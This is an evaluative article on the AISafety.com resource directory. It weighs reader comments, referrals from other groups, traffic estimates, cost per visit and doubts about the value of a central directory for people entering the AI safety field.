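In 2025, a reader called Tenoke commented that they weren't sure the new map was useful but liked the donation guide, which had led them to make a small donation. They had almost missed the link to a fund because it looked like ordinary text, and other would-be donors may have missed it entirely. Robertson replied that links had become less obvious since the team brightened the text around them.

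Some requests led directly to changes. When a LessWrong user called MondSemmel asked for a more prominent "Last updated" date, Robertson moved it to just below the title of each resource page, where it helps visitors decide how far to trust the list.

The redesign got the warmest response. One commenter now felt "significantly more comfortable" sending the site to professionals who were new to AI safety. Robertson asked what had held them back before but got no answer in the thread. Another commenter, who had used the old site extensively, called the new one a substantial improvement.

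A commenter from AI Safety Quest, a volunteer group that offers navigation calls, wrote under *New homepage for AI safety resources* that the group's navigators share AISafety.com more than any other resource and could run about a third of their calls as a guided tour of it. This is better evidence than a compliment about the design, because navigators regularly talk to newcomers and can see what they need. But the two projects also help each other. AISafety.com lists AI Safety Quest as an advisor and has advertised for a webmaster on its behalf.

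Personal connections also make the launch comments weaker evidence, because the volunteers credited on *AISafety.com* are the sort of people who would read and comment on the announcement. Tenoke and Tristan aren't in the credits, which makes their comments a little more convincing, although they could still be friends with people who worked on the site. Tristan called the site "fantastic" on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum and asked whether anything similar existed for other causes.

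There are few comments from which to judge the site's reception. On the EA Forum, the redesign announcement had five comments, two of them replies from Robertson. Five of the team's announcements on Robertson's profile there scored between 9 and 22 points. The map announcement scored 59, so Tenoke's doubts about the map were probably not typical.

### Who sends people to the site

Manifund's 2026 overview of AI safety funders links to AISafety.com's funders page and recommends its funding newsletter. This is a fairly strong recommendation, since whoever compiled the overview had just done similar work. The overview covers only eleven funders, but it gives details that the directory lacks, such as how much each funder gave in 2025 and how many people work there. It is more useful for choosing between large funders, while AISafety.com's longer list is better for finding a small or unusual one.

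High Impact Engineers, a group for engineers who want to do good with their careers, has a page by Fellows called *AI Safety and Governance*. It suggests three resources: a career profile on AI hardware, a podcast on the governance of computing power, and AISafety.com, which Fellows recommends for its job board and directory of organisations. The first two are for hardware specialists, so AISafety.com seems meant to cover everything else.

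Ben and Severin's EA Forum overview of groups that do public outreach about AI risk covered only a handful of groups and sent readers to AISafety.com's communities page and map for "comprehensive directories". Severin may not be a complete outsider, since someone of that name, probably the same person, was one of the authors Robertson wrote to about the list of volunteer projects.

AI Safety Quest's navigators often share AISafety.com, so many newcomers referred to them probably end up on the site. The AI safety organiser Linda Linsefors refers people who feel overwhelmed to AI Safety Quest in *Lots of links*, her own reference list, which she describes as "sporadically maintained" and had last updated in December 2024. Ben and Severin give the same advice to readers who don't know where to start.

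A referral shows that somebody familiar with the field thought the site was worth recommending, but not that anyone followed the link or found something they would otherwise have missed. Adding a link takes almost no effort, and people rarely go back to check whether it helped. All of these referrals also come from people in or close to the AI safety and effective altruism communities. A link from a university careers service would be better evidence that the site reaches people outside them.

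### Visits and outcomes

The only public visitor numbers for AISafety.com seem to be outside estimates. Similarweb (2025), which estimates website traffic, put the site at 38,800 visits in October 2025, compared with 161,300 for BlueDot Impact and 70,000 for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. So AISafety.com is fairly small even within its field, but it gets far more visits than the forum comments would suggest.

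Similarweb (2026) also has estimates for January 2026, but without a visit total. The redesign came between the two months, so the estimates allow a rough comparison of the site before and after it.

| Estimate for AISafety.com | October 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pages per visit | 1.95 | 2.01 |
| Average visit | 1 min 34 s | 1 min 56 s |
| Visits that ended after one page | 48.6% | 51.0% |

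The team hoped the redesign would help people discover more of the resource pages, but the number of pages per visit barely changed, so any such effect was too small to show in these figures. Visits got longer, but estimates for a site of this size are rough, and January may attract different visitors from October, such as people with new year's resolutions about their careers. These measures also suit a directory poorly, because a one-page visit could come from someone who found a course on the events page and left to apply for it, or from someone who gave up.

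The larger-sounding figure of 15,000 unique visitors in 30 days is for a different website, AISafety.info. Steven Kaas reported it in mid-2023, almost a year before the AISafety.com directory opened, in a comment on Manifund's *Creating an interactive FAQ to explain existential risk from AI to all*. He didn't think it was much of a guide to the longer term, because his team had not yet tried to promote the site.

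If every month were like October 2025, AISafety.com would get about 466,000 visits a year, and its funding of roughly $100,000 would come to about 21 cents a visit, not counting the volunteers' time. If one visit in 1,000 led someone to a job, course or project they would otherwise have missed, each of those outcomes would cost about $215, which would be good value. At one visit in 100,000, each would cost about $21,500, and a funder might reasonably prefer to pay for somebody's training directly. No public data shows which rate is closer to the truth.

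The team could estimate the site's effect more precisely with fairly little effort by counting how often visitors click through to each listing and asking a few course providers to include AISafety.com as an answer when they ask applicants how they heard about the course. It has published neither kind of figure, and no public survey of how people entered the field seems to include a figure for the site.

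The grant records don't show the site's effect either. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 announcement lists amounts without written reasons. Only $5,000 of AED's $91,000 came from a second panel of evaluators, which gave special attention to projects related to freedom. AED's total was small for that round, in which several organisations received more than $1 million each.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), a member of the second panel, explained in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that evaluators had no time to investigate every promising application seriously and had to rely heavily on rules of thumb. The grant therefore shows that some well-informed people thought AED was worth funding, but it is not an evaluation of the website.

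### Doubts about a central directory

Mowshowitz also gave low priority to "all meta-level activities and talent development", which would include a directory. He saw plenty of direct work that needed money and expected other evaluators to favour projects that support the field. His view concerned where additional money should go, and he did not specifically criticise AISafety.com. On the other side, he argued that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic might soon have much more money to donate, which would make it more valuable to expand the pool of people and projects they could fund.

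Attracting more people to AI safety is less useful if teams cannot take them on. Before the directory opened, a research engineer on DeepMind's alignment team wrote on the EA Forum that if 100 qualified people wanted to join a team, it could probably absorb only a handful a year, because management capacity was scarcer than money or interested researchers. Sending that team another 20 applicants would not create any more places. The team might get slightly better recruits, but most of the extra applicants would spend time on unsuccessful applications.

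However, the founder toolkit and the list of funders could help people start organisations that then hire others, and the donation guide has already helped at least one reader. Volunteer projects can also take people who don't have a job in the field. But new organisations need experienced managers too, so these pages can only ease the shortage slowly. For now, the worry seems justified for the jobs page and the more selective training programmes, but much less so for the rest of the site.

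A central list also gives the people who run it some power over which groups newcomers see. This concern is an inference from how the site works, as nobody seems to have accused the AISafety.com team of misusing that power. The recommended picks on the homepage probably have the strongest influence. Referrals extend the team's influence, because when a navigator walks a caller through the site, the team's choices shape advice that the caller may think is independent.

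Mowshowitz has a similar worry about charity, where he thinks donors leave too many decisions to large institutions. He advises them to use their own local knowledge, since projects that look good to everyone have probably already found funding. A directory could likewise make it harder for smaller groups to recruit if newcomers all join the ones that are easiest to find.

Readers' suggestions limit the team's influence a little. After one reader noticed that an organisation was missing from the map, Robertson added it. Another suggested four newsletters and three podcasts for the media page, and Robertson added some of them. He didn't explain why he left out the others, which is normal for a busy editor, but the final decision was his. Readers can get a group listed this way, but that doesn't make it a recommended pick.

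Ben and Severin handle this influence differently in their overview. They find ControlAI's strategy the most convincing but warn that the group can't yet take many volunteers. They think the protest group PauseAI is best equipped to take in new members, and they disclose that they run sessions on its chat server. This gives newcomers an opinion and enough information to judge how much weight to give it. AISafety.com gives one-line reasons for its picks, such as "Standard intro course", which are much harder to dispute.

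Finally, some people need advice more than a list. The DeepMind engineer was replying to a web developer in Japan who had spent about 15 hours reading about AI safety careers and had more questions than at the start. The developer wanted a good list of organisations, with a short note on what made each one different, and AISafety.com's map now provides much of that. But they also wanted to know whether anyone needed their web design skills and whether living in Asia would be a problem. The engineer's answers helped them decide to take a course on machine learning safety.

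The engineer's long personal reply answered those questions better than any list could have, but the engineer couldn't write one to everyone who visits AISafety.com in a month. AI Safety Quest's calls suggest a way to combine the directory with personal advice, with a navigator choosing the few listings that matter to the caller. AI Safety Quest estimates that a third of its calls could be a tour of the site, which may also mean that some callers wouldn't have needed a call if they had found AISafety.com first.
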